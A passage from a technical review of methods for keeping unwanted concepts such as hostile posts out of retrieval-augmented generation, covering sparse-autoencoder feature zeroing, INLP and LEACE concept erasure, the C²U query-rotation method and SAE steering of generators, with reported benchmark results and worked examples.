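The BEIR row matters most to an operator who wants to reuse an existing SAE. Kang and colleagues trained their SAE on MS MARCO, while BEIR is a set of search tests on other subjects. With 32 active features, the loss on BEIR was 31 per cent, nearly twice the loss on MS MARCO.

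Keeping more features active reduces the loss but makes each feature harder to interpret. Park and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time with 32 active features and 76.4 per cent with 128.

Shin and Kim use 32 active features and no contrastive loss. They do not report how well the retriever works with the reconstructions. Since they decode only the query and search the original index, the figures in the table may not apply exactly to their method. A larger SAE would probably not help much, since tripling the number of features from 4,096 to 12,288 raised the variance explained only from 91.4 to 92.6 per cent.

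### Amplifying a feature

Kang and colleagues amplified features instead of switching them off. In one experiment, they found the feature most active in each query and amplified it in the documents that answered the query. Mean reciprocal rank rose to a perfect 1.0 at the highest setting, but they used the list of correct answers to choose which documents to alter, which makes the score less impressive. Amplifying features in the query also helped at first, but the results got worse once the change reached about twice a feature's typical strength.

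Kang and colleagues also tried questions with more than one kind of answer. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", they amplified either a feature for employment and salaries or one for learning and growth. Amplifying the first increased the number of top-five results about employment from two to three, and amplifying the second increased the number about learning from three to five. The count rose in nine of ten such cases across two retrievers. In the tenth, a feature labelled with words such as "energy" and "healing" had no effect on the results for a question about rehabilitation therapy. They warn that the link between features and results is only correlational, so an edit may not have the intended effect.

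A feature that amplifies a concept when strengthened may not suppress it when zeroed. Amplification works if a single feature points roughly in the concept's direction, but suppression has to reach every active feature that carries part of the concept. In the tilted example, strengthening the bridge feature would easily bring up bridge documents, but zeroing it leaves almost a quarter of the query's bridge component.

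### Four queries with one feature zeroed

Shin and Kim did test suppression. They give four examples, each with one feature set to zero.

| Feature | Query | Top results before | Top results after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial safety | Updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators | Safety in maintenance and repair work | Rest breaks for drivers; permits for filming |
| Jumping activities | A record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials | Five sentences about jumping | Mostly records in other events |
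| Bridge infrastructure | Bridge construction delayed by new safety requirements | Bridges, delays and safety work | Revised plans, delays and ship construction |
| Climate change awareness | A government policy shift on carbon tax credits | Carbon taxes and climate policy | General policy and tax changes |

In the industrial-safety case, the original top result fell to ninth place. The sentences now ranked above it were still about rules and whom they apply to, so the edit preserved part of the question's meaning.

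The jumping case shows that an explicit mention of the concept can survive the edit. A sentence that calls Mike Powell the world record holder in the long jump stayed in fourth place after the edit. Its score rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495, but most scores in these examples rose, so the increase alone means little. If the target were hostility towards an ethnic group, a hostile sentence that stayed in fourth place would still reach the generator.

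The climate case shows the opposite problem. Zeroing the feature removed the specific subject of the question but not the broader environmental theme. The user asked about carbon tax credits, and after the edit no sentence in the top five mentioned carbon. The third result was about a change made because of privacy complaints. But a sentence about Sweden's environmental tax shift appeared in fourth place, and one about a rewrite of British energy policy rose from fourth to second.

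These are selected examples, and Shin and Kim did not measure suppression over a large set of queries. They also compared the original query with one that they had both edited and decoded. Decoding alone can reorder results with similar scores, so some of the changes may not come from zeroing the feature. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third list of results from a query that they decoded without editing.

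None of the four targets is biased or unsafe content, since the industrial-safety feature concerns advice on preventing accidents. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) targets unsafe content in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A language model rated directions in CLIP's weights by how closely they relate to hate, violence, self-harm and four other categories. The method sets strongly related directions to zero and reverses moderately related ones. But this changes the model's weights for every query, and the directions are not SAE features, so the method does not fill the gap left by Shin and Kim.

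### When the label and the concept differ

Zeroing a feature affects every input that activates it, which may be more or fewer than its label suggests. Shin and Kim's feature 1427 is active for the football club Ajax, the warship HMS Ajax and the hero of Greek myth, so zeroing it to remove football would also affect queries about the Trojan War. Another feature covers both the translation program Rosetta and the school Rosemont, which have little in common apart from their spelling. A feature that seems to represent hostility to a group could likewise turn out to track the group's name, in which case zeroing it would also affect neutral questions about the group.

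Some of Kang and colleagues' features have the same problem. A passage on the hourly fees of divorce lawyers activated a feature labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". Another feature, labelled with terms for health and disease, was among the top five for a query about prisms in eyeglasses and a query about eucalyptus trees.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers and tested how well labels described the features. One language model wrote each label from the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some that did not activate it. Another model, given only the label, predicted whether the feature would be active in other abstracts. The median correlation between its confidence and the truth was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy,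 but only between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science. Label quality therefore depends a good deal on the subject, so an operator would need to check the labels on the collection in use.

A concept can also be spread over several features. O'Neill and colleagues found "feature families", in which a broad "parent" feature is active alongside several narrower "child" features. They also compared SAEs of different sizes and found that one feature in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one, each for a subtopic. Zeroing only the parent or one child would leave the rest of the family active. A larger SAE gives the operator finer control, but the operator has to find more features to suppress the whole concept.

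### Tests on whole benchmarks

The best test of feature zeroing over a full set of queries targets language preference. A multilingual retriever tends to return passages in the language of the question even when passages in other languages answer it better. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this preference from multilingual-e5-large, a retriever related to the one Shin and Kim used.

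They measured how often each SAE feature was active in texts in each of ten languages. For each language, they zeroed the features active in at least 99.9 per cent of its texts, along with any that reached this level in two or more languages, in both queries and documents. They also decoded the embeddings without zeroing any features, a control that Shin and Kim left out.

In both tests, every passage in the collection exists in several languages, and all versions of the right passage count as correct. The table gives nDCG for the first 20 results. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top.

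| Embeddings | Belebele (10 languages) | XQuAD (6 languages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Decoded, nothing zeroed | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Decoded, language features zeroed | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Decoding without zeroing the features made almost no difference, so the gain came from zeroing them. For questions in Chinese, the first 20 results included an average of 17.4 wrong passages before the edit, 17.0 of them in Chinese. Zeroing the features reduced this to 13.2 wrong passages, 5.3 of them in Chinese. That is a large improvement, but Chinese passages still made up 40 per cent of the wrong results, compared with a tenth of the collection.

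The result was very sensitive to the choice of features. Lowering the threshold from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent added features to the list, and nDCG on Belebele fell to 0.482, below the original retriever. At 99.5 per cent it was 0.087, so the search had practically stopped working. Zeroing only the features unique to one language gave 0.518, which was also worse than no edit. Most of the benefit came from features that several languages share, although their link to any one language is less obvious. With a second retriever, jina-embeddings-v3, the whole method raised nDCG on Belebele only from 0.540 to 0.543.

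These results may not carry over to a safety filter, for two reasons. First, the SAE has 262,144 features and allows 4,096 of them to be active at once. This probably explains why decoding caused no loss in performance, but 4,096 directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions must overlap. Second, features for a language are unusually easy to find because they can be active in every text in that language. Hostility occurs in a small share of passages, so no feature for it would be active in 99.9 per cent of the texts on a subject, and an operator would have to find its features another way.

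In *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) edited only the query, not the documents. They looked for SAE features that change when helpful extra text is added to a query, and combined those features' directions into a steering vector. They then added this vector to the query inside the retriever, at a layer before the final embedding.

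The gains were small. With Qwen3-Embedding, nDCG (out of 100) rose from 36.35 to 36.37 on MS MARCO and from 58.4 to 59.1 on the smaller TREC DL 2019 benchmark. On that benchmark, a vector made from random features gave 58.3, and the original vector with its sign reversed gave 57.8. The choice of features therefore mattered slightly. A vector that was too strong sharply reduced performance.

Dong and colleagues also built a vector for the effect of spelling mistakes and subtracted it from the query, which is closer to suppression. This changed nDCG by −0.2 to +0.9 points on four benchmarks, so a moderate edit to the query can leave ordinary search nearly intact. The experiment does not show whether the edit could keep a particular kind of document out of the results.

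### A query that does not contain the concept

Zeroing can remove a concept from a query only if the query contains it. All of Shin and Kim's queries contained the concept being zeroed. For example, a question about the longest jump activates a feature for jumping. But the people a safety filter should protect often ask neutral questions. Someone who asks which parks have playgrounds may get a hostile post that also mentions playgrounds. The hostility feature is inactive in the question, so zeroing it changes nothing, and the post still matches on playgrounds. Duan and colleagues found a similar gap with their learned directions. Subtracting the target documents' directions from queries had no effect because the queries barely contained them.

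Zeroing the feature in the documents too can make matters worse. With features at right angles, zeroing the bridge feature in the worked example's documents turns A into $(0, 0.28)$ and B into $(0, 0.96)$. If the operator then rescales them to length 1, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues do, both become $(0, 1)$. The edited query, also $(0, 1)$, then gives both documents a score of 1, so the scores no longer reflect that A is mainly about bridges.

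This is the right outcome for language, because a passage should not rank lower for being in French, but in a content filter it would make the hostile post look like an ordinary post about playgrounds. Without the rescaling, the scores would be the same as when the operator edits only the query. Zeroing a feature in the query or the documents can stop a concept from raising a document's score, but it cannot make the concept count against the document. For that, the operator needs a negative strength in the query or a record of which documents contain the feature.

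On a graphics processor, Kim, Yoon and colleagues' method takes 0.0445 milliseconds to edit a stored vector, and encoding the text again takes 0.8206 milliseconds. At those speeds, editing the 21 million Wikipedia passages in Lewis and colleagues' index would take about 16 minutes, compared with nearly five hours for encoding them again. Neither figure includes reading or writing the data. The edit needs only the stored vectors, not the text, but the operator would have to repeat it for each new policy.

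### Indexing documents by their features

Park and colleagues offer a different way to handle the document side. Their system, concept-level sparse retrieval, does not decode the features at all. It treats them like words in a traditional search engine and keeps a list, for each feature, of the passages in which it is active. The score of a passage is a sum over the features that it shares with the query:

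$$s(q, d) = \sum_{i \in q \cap d} f_q(q, i)\; f_d(d, i)\; \mathrm{idf}(i)$$

Here $f_q$ and $f_d$ grow with the strength of feature $i$ in the query and the passage, but level off so that one very strong feature cannot dominate. The document term also adjusts for the total strength of the passage's features. The last factor gives rare features more weight:

$$\mathrm{idf}(i) = \log\frac{|D|}{1 + n_i}$$

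where $|D|$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n_i$ the number in which feature $i$ is active.

Park and colleagues tested two versions on MS MARCO, one storing at most 24 features per passage and the other at most 65. The table compares them with BM25, which matches words, and SPLADE, which uses a neural network to choose and weight words.

| System | Mean reciprocal rank (top ten) | Index size | Average terms per passage |
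| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.67 GB | 39 words |
| SPLADE-max | 0.340 | 2.60 GB | 92 words |
| Up to 24 features | 0.343 | 0.57 GB | 23 features |
| Up to 65 features | 0.368 | 1.27 GB | 65 features |

SimLM's original embeddings scored 0.411, so indexing by features still loses about a tenth of the retriever's performance. But feature indexing keeps much of the retriever's ability to match different words for the same thing. On 988 questions where BM25 did not find the right passage in its first 1,000 results, the larger version scored 0.143 and SimLM scored 0.185. *PUMA* (2026) applies the same idea to a multimodal encoder, which handles more than one type of input, and ranks items by the inner product of their feature strengths.

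Park and colleagues built their system to make search easier to interpret and more efficient, and did not use it to suppress concepts, but it would make some edits simpler. An operator could ignore a feature by leaving its term out of the sum, with no decoding step or reconstruction residual to handle. The operator could also ignore different features for different users with a single index. The list for a hostility feature would show which passages contain it, so the operator could lower their scores or drop them even when the question is neutral.

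Concepts spread over several features would still be hard to suppress. When a user asks "when does the fall start", the right passage shares at least five features with the query, including ones for the meanings of "fall", for October weather and for solstices. If the retriever ignores one, the others still match. The limit on stored features could also keep a concept out of the index. If a long post about a playground contains one insulting sentence, 24 other features may be stronger than the one for hostility, and the index would then not record the insult.

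## Removing a concept direction from queries and documents

Zeroing a feature works only if the SAE has learned one that matches the concept. Linear concept erasure doesn't need such a feature, because it uses labelled examples of the concept supplied by the operator. Two erasure algorithms, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), hide the concept from linear classifiers. But a concept that no linear classifier can detect may still affect how a retriever ranks documents.

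### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP. Its inputs are a set of vectors and a label for each, such as "hostile" or "not hostile". The algorithm trains a linear classifier to predict the label. With two classes, the classifier has a single weight vector $w_1$, and projecting that direction out of every vector makes the classifier useless. Other directions may still carry part of the concept, so the algorithm trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects out its direction as well, and repeats this until a new classifier can do no better than chance. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with all $w_i$ scaled to length 1, the projection after $m$ rounds is

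$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i w_i^\top$$

The aim is linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict the label from the edited vectors better than by always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on gender in GloVe, a set of word embeddings. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten that people had chosen from word pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. People choosing word pairs evidently miss some of the ways gender affects the vectors.

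INLP can remove a lot of the space. When it was tested on part-of-speech information in the language model BERT, with 18 categories, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. Much of this removal may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the group means. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

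### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same mean, which explains why one projection can be enough.

One half of the proof shows that if all classes share a mean, no linear predictor can beat one that ignores the vector. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so this average is the same for every class. For convex losses, including those usually used to train classifiers, replacing every output with this average never raises the expected loss.

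LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It needs the mean $\mu$ of all the vectors, their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries vary together, and the difference $\delta$ between the mean with the concept and the mean without it. For a concept that is either present or absent, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

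$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how much more of the concept is in $x$ than in the average vector, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$ from $x$. This requires no training loop. In the part-of-speech test, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

LEACE differs from an ordinary projection in two ways that affect retrieval. Its matrix is usually not symmetric, so editing the query no longer gives the same scores as editing every document. It also sets the amount of the concept in every vector to the average instead of zero, so a query that started below average ends up with more of the concept.

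### Why a hidden concept can still be retrieved

The retriever's score $q^\top u$ is a linear function of the document's vector $u$. If an operator applies LEACE to the document vectors, documents with and without the concept therefore have the same average score for any query, at least on the data used to fit the projection. But the retriever returns only the documents with the highest scores, so it can still favor one group over the other.

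Suppose four hostile posts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 against a query, and four harmless posts score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, but the top two results are hostile. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still help rank members of one group above the other when the group means are equal.

The concept may also survive in a form that linear classifiers miss. After the 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured the share of gender-biased words among the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession word. The correlation between this share and the profession's own bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734 after the edit. Some of the remaining correlation is harmless, since "chemist" should stay close to other sciences. But a dense retriever searches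 for nearest neighbours, so this test is more relevant to a filter than a classifier's accuracy.

Linear guarding also applies to the data as a whole, not to each part. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender while a classifier can still detect gender among the nurses. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they erased gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies. Before the erasure, the rate at which a profession classifier recognised the right profession differed by 0.198 between men and women. The erasure reduced this gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised it back to 0.158.

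Even a perfect erasure would only stop the concept from affecting which documents the retriever returns. A hostile post about playgrounds would still match a neutral question about them, as it would after feature zeroing.

### Erasing language and source from document embeddings

Making retrieval indifferent to a concept is the right goal when the concept only interferes with the search. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to collections whose documents come from different sources or are in different languages. One contains summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian, and another contains summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal services LexisNexis and Oyez. The researchers used each document as a query to look for its counterpart in another language or source.

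The table gives the share of documents for which the counterpart came first, using the multilingual model E5-large.

| Pair of languages or sources | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German and Italian | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| German and French | 0.300 | 0.852 |
| French and Italian | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 | 0.381 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 | 0.791 |
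| Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 | 0.792 |

All ten embedding models improved on all six pairs, but the size of the gain depended on the model. MiniLM, a small and mostly English model, rose only from 0.003 to 0.023 on German and Italian, because removing the language signal does not add the knowledge of Italian that the model lacks.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether LEACE harms other searches. They took projections fitted to the court cases, or to a mix of newspaper articles and congressional bills, and applied them to standard legal and news search benchmarks. Average nDCG did not fall for either model they tried. By contrast, decoding from an SAE lowered the score of Kang and colleagues' retriever by up to a third before they edited anything.

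LEACE will probably be less effective in a content filter. It worked best when the strongest pattern in the embeddings accounted for a large share of their variance, and in these collections that pattern tends to be the language or source. Hostility in a forum is much rarer and probably accounts for little of the variance. LEACE also needs a label for every document used to fit it. Retrieval did not improve when Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source from English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles.

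Their queries were also whole documents, while RAG queries are usually short. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work that had mixed results when it used LEACE to remove language in multilingual search, and suggest that short queries may be one reason. (Zeroing SAE features for language did help Kim, Yoon and colleagues with short questions.)

Erasing language produces the largest gains in the table because a German query can now retrieve Italian documents that the retriever used to rank too low. The same effect would be a problem for a safety filter, because erasing hostility could cause neutral questions to retrieve hostile posts that used to rank too low to appear.

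### Rotating the query away from a concept

Duan and colleagues' Compositional Concept Unlearning (C²U) uses four steps to push the query away from the concept instead of making the query neutral.

**The direction.** The operator provides a profile of 20 documents that contain the concept, along with some ordinary texts as calibration controls. Let $\mu_t$ and $\mu_c$ be the means of their embeddings. The difference $\mu_t - \mu_c$, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $v$ towards the concept. The method then reverses it and adjusts each entry:

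$$g = \text{normalize}(-D^{-1}v)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries depend on the average squared value of each embedding coordinate in the control texts. Dividing by $D$ makes the edit smaller in coordinates that are large in ordinary text.

**The gate.** A query unrelated to the concept should stay as it is. The method therefore compares the query's similarity to the two means, now scaled to length 1:

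$$z(q) = q^\top \hat\mu_t - q^\top \hat\mu_c$$

$$s(q) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{z(q) - z_{50}}{z_{95} - z_{50}}\right)\right)$$

Here $z_{50}$ and $z_{95}$ are the median and 95th percentile of $z$ over the control texts. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. If a query's $z$ is at or below the median, $s = 0$ and the method returns the query unchanged.

Duan and colleagues train a dictionary of 64 to 2,048 unlabelled directions, called atoms, and express $g$ as a weighted sum of them. An extra atom supplies whatever the dictionary cannot express. In the version they tested, the sum equals $g$ apart from rounding, so for a single concept the edit is the same as rotating the query directly towards $g$. They do not claim that their proofs show an advantage over using $g$ directly.

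**The rotation.** The method asks for an angle $\theta = 0.3\,s(q)$ radians but caps the rotation at 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $q$ and $g$, the edited query is

$$q' = \text{normalize}(q + k\,g), \qquad k = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin(\varphi - \theta)}$$

In the earlier housing example, the query was $(0.8, 0.6)$, where the second entry stands for hostility. The hostile post $(0.6, 0.8)$ scored 0.96 and the air-quality report $(1, 0)$ scored 0.80. With $g = (0, -1)$ and a rotation of 0.2 radians, $k$ is about 0.22 and the query becomes $(0.903, 0.429)$. The report now ranks first by a narrow margin, scoring 0.903 to the post's 0.885. The query still has most of its hostile component, and a post with a slightly larger initial lead would have stayed first.

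### How far a score can move

The cap on the rotation also limits the change in any document's score. For a document $u$ of length 1,

$$|q'^\top u - q^\top u| = |(q' - q)^\top u| \le \lVert q' - q \rVert$$

The last quantity is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, separated by the angle $\theta$:

$$\lVert q' - q \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta} = 2\sin(\theta/2) \le 2\sin(0.1) \approx 0.20$$

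No document's score can rise or fall by more than about 0.20. The gap between two documents can therefore change by at most about 0.40, when one falls and the other rises by the full amount, so a document that leads another by more than that will stay ahead of it.

Leads of that size are rare, so the bound gives little protection to ordinary searches. In one of Shin and Kim's examples, the first and fifth results were only 0.005 apart, and a rotation well within the cap could reorder the whole list.

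The limit is tighter for similar documents. The gap between documents $u_1$ and $u_2$ can change by at most $0.20 \times \lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert$. If a hostile and a harmless post about the same playground have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between them is 0.447 and the gap can change by at most 0.09. The edit affects both posts similarly, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

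### Results on five datasets

Duan and colleagues tested C²U on five datasets, each with four encoders and three random seeds, which gives 60 test units. Each unit had an index of 100 documents with the concept and 300 without it. There were 100 target queries, which seek the concept, and 300 control queries, which do not. The table gives the percentage of target queries with at least one unwanted document in the top five.

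| Dataset | Concept to suppress | Property to preserve | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Product category | 96.8 | 90.5 |
| ArXiv papers | Attacks on computer systems | Subject category | 97.8 | 92.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | Film genre | Sentiment | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Genre of the source text | Logical relation between the sentences | 94.6 | 91.2 |
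| TOFU fictional biographies | Sensitive topic | Author's identity | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | | | 94.7 | 90.5 |

The reduction is small. Nine out of ten target queries still returned an unwanted document, and one such document can be enough to affect the generator's answer. The share of unwanted documents among the top five fell by more, about 11.6 percentage points on average, so C²U often removed some unwanted documents but not all.

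On average, control queries retrieved documents with their own label slightly more often than before, and the percentage with an unwanted document in the top five fell by 5.7 points. The effect varied a lot by encoder. On Amazon, the drop for target queries ranged from 2.0 points with BGE to 14.0 with E5.

These percentages are hard to apply to a real collection because the index is so small. A quarter of the documents contain the concept, so five documents picked at random would include at least one of them about 76 per cent of the time. C²U closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original 94.7 per cent and this chance level. In a forum where one post in a hundred is hostile, the starting rate would be much lower and the drop could be quite different. The IMDB results deserve little weight because the target queries are all identical to one another, as are the control queries.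 None of the target concepts is prejudice or instructions for causing harm, although research on computer attacks is fairly close to the latter.

A larger rotation might suppress the concept more, and 76.5 per cent of target queries reached the cap of 0.2 radians. Duan and colleagues tried caps of up to 1.0 radian, but a separate rule kept the cosine between the old and new query at 0.98 or higher, which limits the rotation to 0.2003 radians. These trials therefore did not test a stronger edit.

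### Comparison with other methods

Duan and colleagues ran several other methods on the same queries. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the five datasets. "Loss for control queries" is the drop in how often the top five results include a document with the query's own label, and "target exposure" is the change in how often they include an unwanted document. Negative numbers are good in both columns.

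| Method | What it can use | Drop for target queries | Loss for control queries | Target exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C²U | Profile and unlabelled controls | 4.3 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Random noise | Nothing about the concept | 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| INLP | Also 400 labelled examples | 5.7 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| LEACE | Also 400 labelled examples | 9.1 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Embedder control (adapted) | Also 400 labelled examples | 48.1 | 1.0 | −17.5 |
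| Document filter | Which documents have the concept | 10.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 |

These methods have access to different information, so the table does not compare them on equal terms. LEACE suppressed about twice as much as C²U, but C²U had the advantage of not raising target exposure.

The embedder-control method had by far the largest effect. It left 46.6 per cent of target queries with an unwanted document, below the 76 per cent expected by chance, so it must have ranked documents lower for containing the concept. It also lowered target exposure on four of the five datasets. Its main drawback was a 5.6-point loss on ArXiv control queries. An operator who can label 400 examples has good reason to try it before C²U.

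Duan and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the method Kim and colleagues used, which retrained a retriever to offset a generator's bias. The adaptation instead fits a linear map to the labelled vectors and applies it to the queries. Duan and colleagues also adapted three other methods that the table leaves out. One of these, CURE, failed a check on its side effects, so they set its strength to zero and it had no effect. Poor results for an adaptation are weak evidence about the original method.

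The document filter's 10.8-point reduction is surprisingly small, since a filter that knows which documents contain the concept could in principle remove all of them. In a later experiment, a version of this filter reduced retrieval of each of four concepts by at least 71.8 points, so the smaller reduction probably reflects how Duan and colleagues set up the filter rather than a limit on filtering.

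### When unwanted documents reach other users

In a second set of tests, Duan and colleagues found that INLP and LEACE both reduced unwanted results for target queries but increased them for control queries. They tested three versions of every query: unchanged, with an inserted instruction, and with a suffix of adversarial noise. For target queries, they measured the share of unwanted documents in the top five. For control queries, they filled a 512-token context with the top-ranked documents and checked whether any was unwanted.

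On Amazon, INLP lowered the unwanted share for target queries by 15.8 points and raised control exposure by 17.6 points, averaged over the three versions. In the version with unchanged queries, it lowered the unwanted share by 31.2 points and raised control exposure by 20.1. An operator who checked only the target queries would conclude that INLP worked well and miss that many other users had started to receive the documents it was meant to suppress.

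INLP and LEACE each lowered the unwanted share and raised control exposure in 13 of 15 combinations, which came from five datasets with three versions apiece. C²U never raised control exposure, and the embedder-control adaptation raised it only in the three IMDB combinations.

Duan and colleagues did not test the cause, but projection may remove a negative component in the query that helps to keep unwanted documents out of the results. Suppose a control query has a component of −0.3 along the concept's direction and an unwanted document has a component of 0.6. Their product lowers the document's score by 0.18. Projection sets the query's component to zero, so the document's score rises by 0.18. LEACE can have a stronger effect because it adds some of the concept to any query that has less than average. C²U only rotates queries away from the concept, which is probably why it avoids the problem.

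Some of the increase may be unrelated to the concept. Random noise also raised control exposure in most of the combinations where it suppressed anything. Disturbing a control query makes its results less precise, and less precise results will often include an unwanted document when a quarter of the documents in the index are unwanted.

Any test of a retrieval edit should measure exposure for control queries as well as suppression for target queries. In the housing office, most people who ask about playgrounds are not looking for hostile posts. A filter that hides these posts from the few who seek them and shows them to everyone else would be worse than no filter.

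### Why subtraction had no effect

An earlier version of C²U used the dictionary more directly. It averaged the atom weights of the 20 profile documents, kept the 30 largest, and subtracted them from the query's weights, which resembles zeroing the features of an SAE. This had almost no effect because the queries had almost no weight on those 30 atoms (the overlap was about 0.0011). The subtraction rotated the queries by only about 0.00002 radians, a ten-thousandth of the cap.

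Duan and colleagues tried training the dictionary for longer, enlarging it, and adding a penalty to keep the atoms at right angles, but none of these changes made subtraction work. They point out that another dictionary might behave differently, and queries did activate the features that Shin and Kim zeroed. But a dictionary can evidently represent a query and the documents it retrieves with almost entirely different atoms. An operator who finds a feature in documents needs to check that it is also active in queries. If it isn't, the edit has to add a direction that points away from the documents, as C²U does.

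### Several concepts at once

An operator will often want to suppress more than one concept, and separate rotations could add up to a large change. C²U therefore gives all the concepts a shared budget. Each concept $c$ has its own direction and gate and requests an angle $t_c = 0.3\,s_c(q)$. The budget is

$$B = \min\big(0.3\,\max_c s_c(q),\; 0.2\big)$$

If the concepts' angles add up to more than $B$, the method scales them all down by the same factor. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 give angles of 0.3 and 0.15 radians, which total 0.45. Since $B$ is 0.2, the method reduces them to 0.133 and 0.067 radians.

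Duan and colleagues compared the shared budget with averaging the directions into one on four ArXiv topics, judging each method by the topic it suppressed least. The shared budget did better by 4.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 5.1). Its advantage ranged from 1.4 points for artificial intelligence to 14.2 for number theory.

Only this design passed Duan and colleagues' checks and reached a final test on new data. Two designs with two ArXiv topics failed, as did an earlier one with four. Another design, covering three datasets, made target queries for books and electronics on Amazon slightly more likely to return the documents it was meant to suppress. The successful test also used more queries than the earlier ones, and Duan and colleagues do not claim to know why it worked when the others failed.

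## Suppressing harmful-content features inside the generator

Editing the generator's activations might suppress harmful material from both retrieved passages and training data, because the edit acts while the model reads the prompt and writes the answer. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 tried such edits with SAE features, but all five tested the generator on questions or unfinished texts, with no retrieved passages in the prompt.

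### The edit at one token

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, edited Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, just after its sixth layer. For each token, the edit has six steps:

1. Read the activation $x$ that the layer is about to pass on.
2. Encode it with the SAE to get the feature strengths $z$.
3. Set the strength of the chosen feature $j$ to a fixed value $c$.
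4. Decode the changed strengths into a vector.
5. Add back the reconstruction residual.
6. Pass the result to the next layer, which carries on as usual.

With the residual restored, the edit adds $(c - z_j)\,w_j$ to the activation. Zeroing the feature therefore leaves a token's activation unchanged if the feature was already inactive there, as it is for most tokens in ordinary text. But clamping the feature to 12, as O'Brien and colleagues did, adds $12\,w_j$ to the activation of each of these tokens, whatever the text is about.

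Researchers have tried weakening features that carry harmful content so that the model gives a cleaner answer, strengthening features that lead to refusal so that it gives none, and combining the two. A family that asks the housing office where to live should get an answer even if one retrieved post is hostile. Weakening suits this kind of question better, because refusing a harmless request is over-refusal.

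### Weakening toxic features

An ordinary SAE may not learn a feature for toxicity at all. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, therefore reserved one feature for it and trained that feature on labels. Their loss adds a second term to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} + \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(h_0),\, y\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the raw strength of the reserved feature, and the sigmoid turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The label $y$ is the text's toxicity on the same scale, as scored by Google's Perspective API. The cross-entropy CE is large when the two numbers are far apart. Every token received the score of its whole text, so even the word "the" was labeled toxic when it appeared in an insult. Härle and colleagues expected these errors to average out over many texts.

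The experiments used the version of Llama-3-8B without chat training. The SAE was applied to the output of the feed-forward part of block 25, one of many contributions to the activation that the model passes from layer to layer. At run time, the SAE's output replaced the original output, without the reconstruction error added back, and the reserved feature was set to $\alpha h_0$. With $\alpha$ between −50 and −100, the toxicity of the model's continuations fell by about 15 per cent on average, and by up to 30 per cent for the most toxic prompts. Scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

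The same Perspective API labelled the training data and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with that tool. Training pushes $h_0$ below zero for harmless tokens, so multiplying it by −100 gives a large positive number, which by the formula should push those tokens towards toxicity. Setting the feature to a fixed negative value would avoid this.

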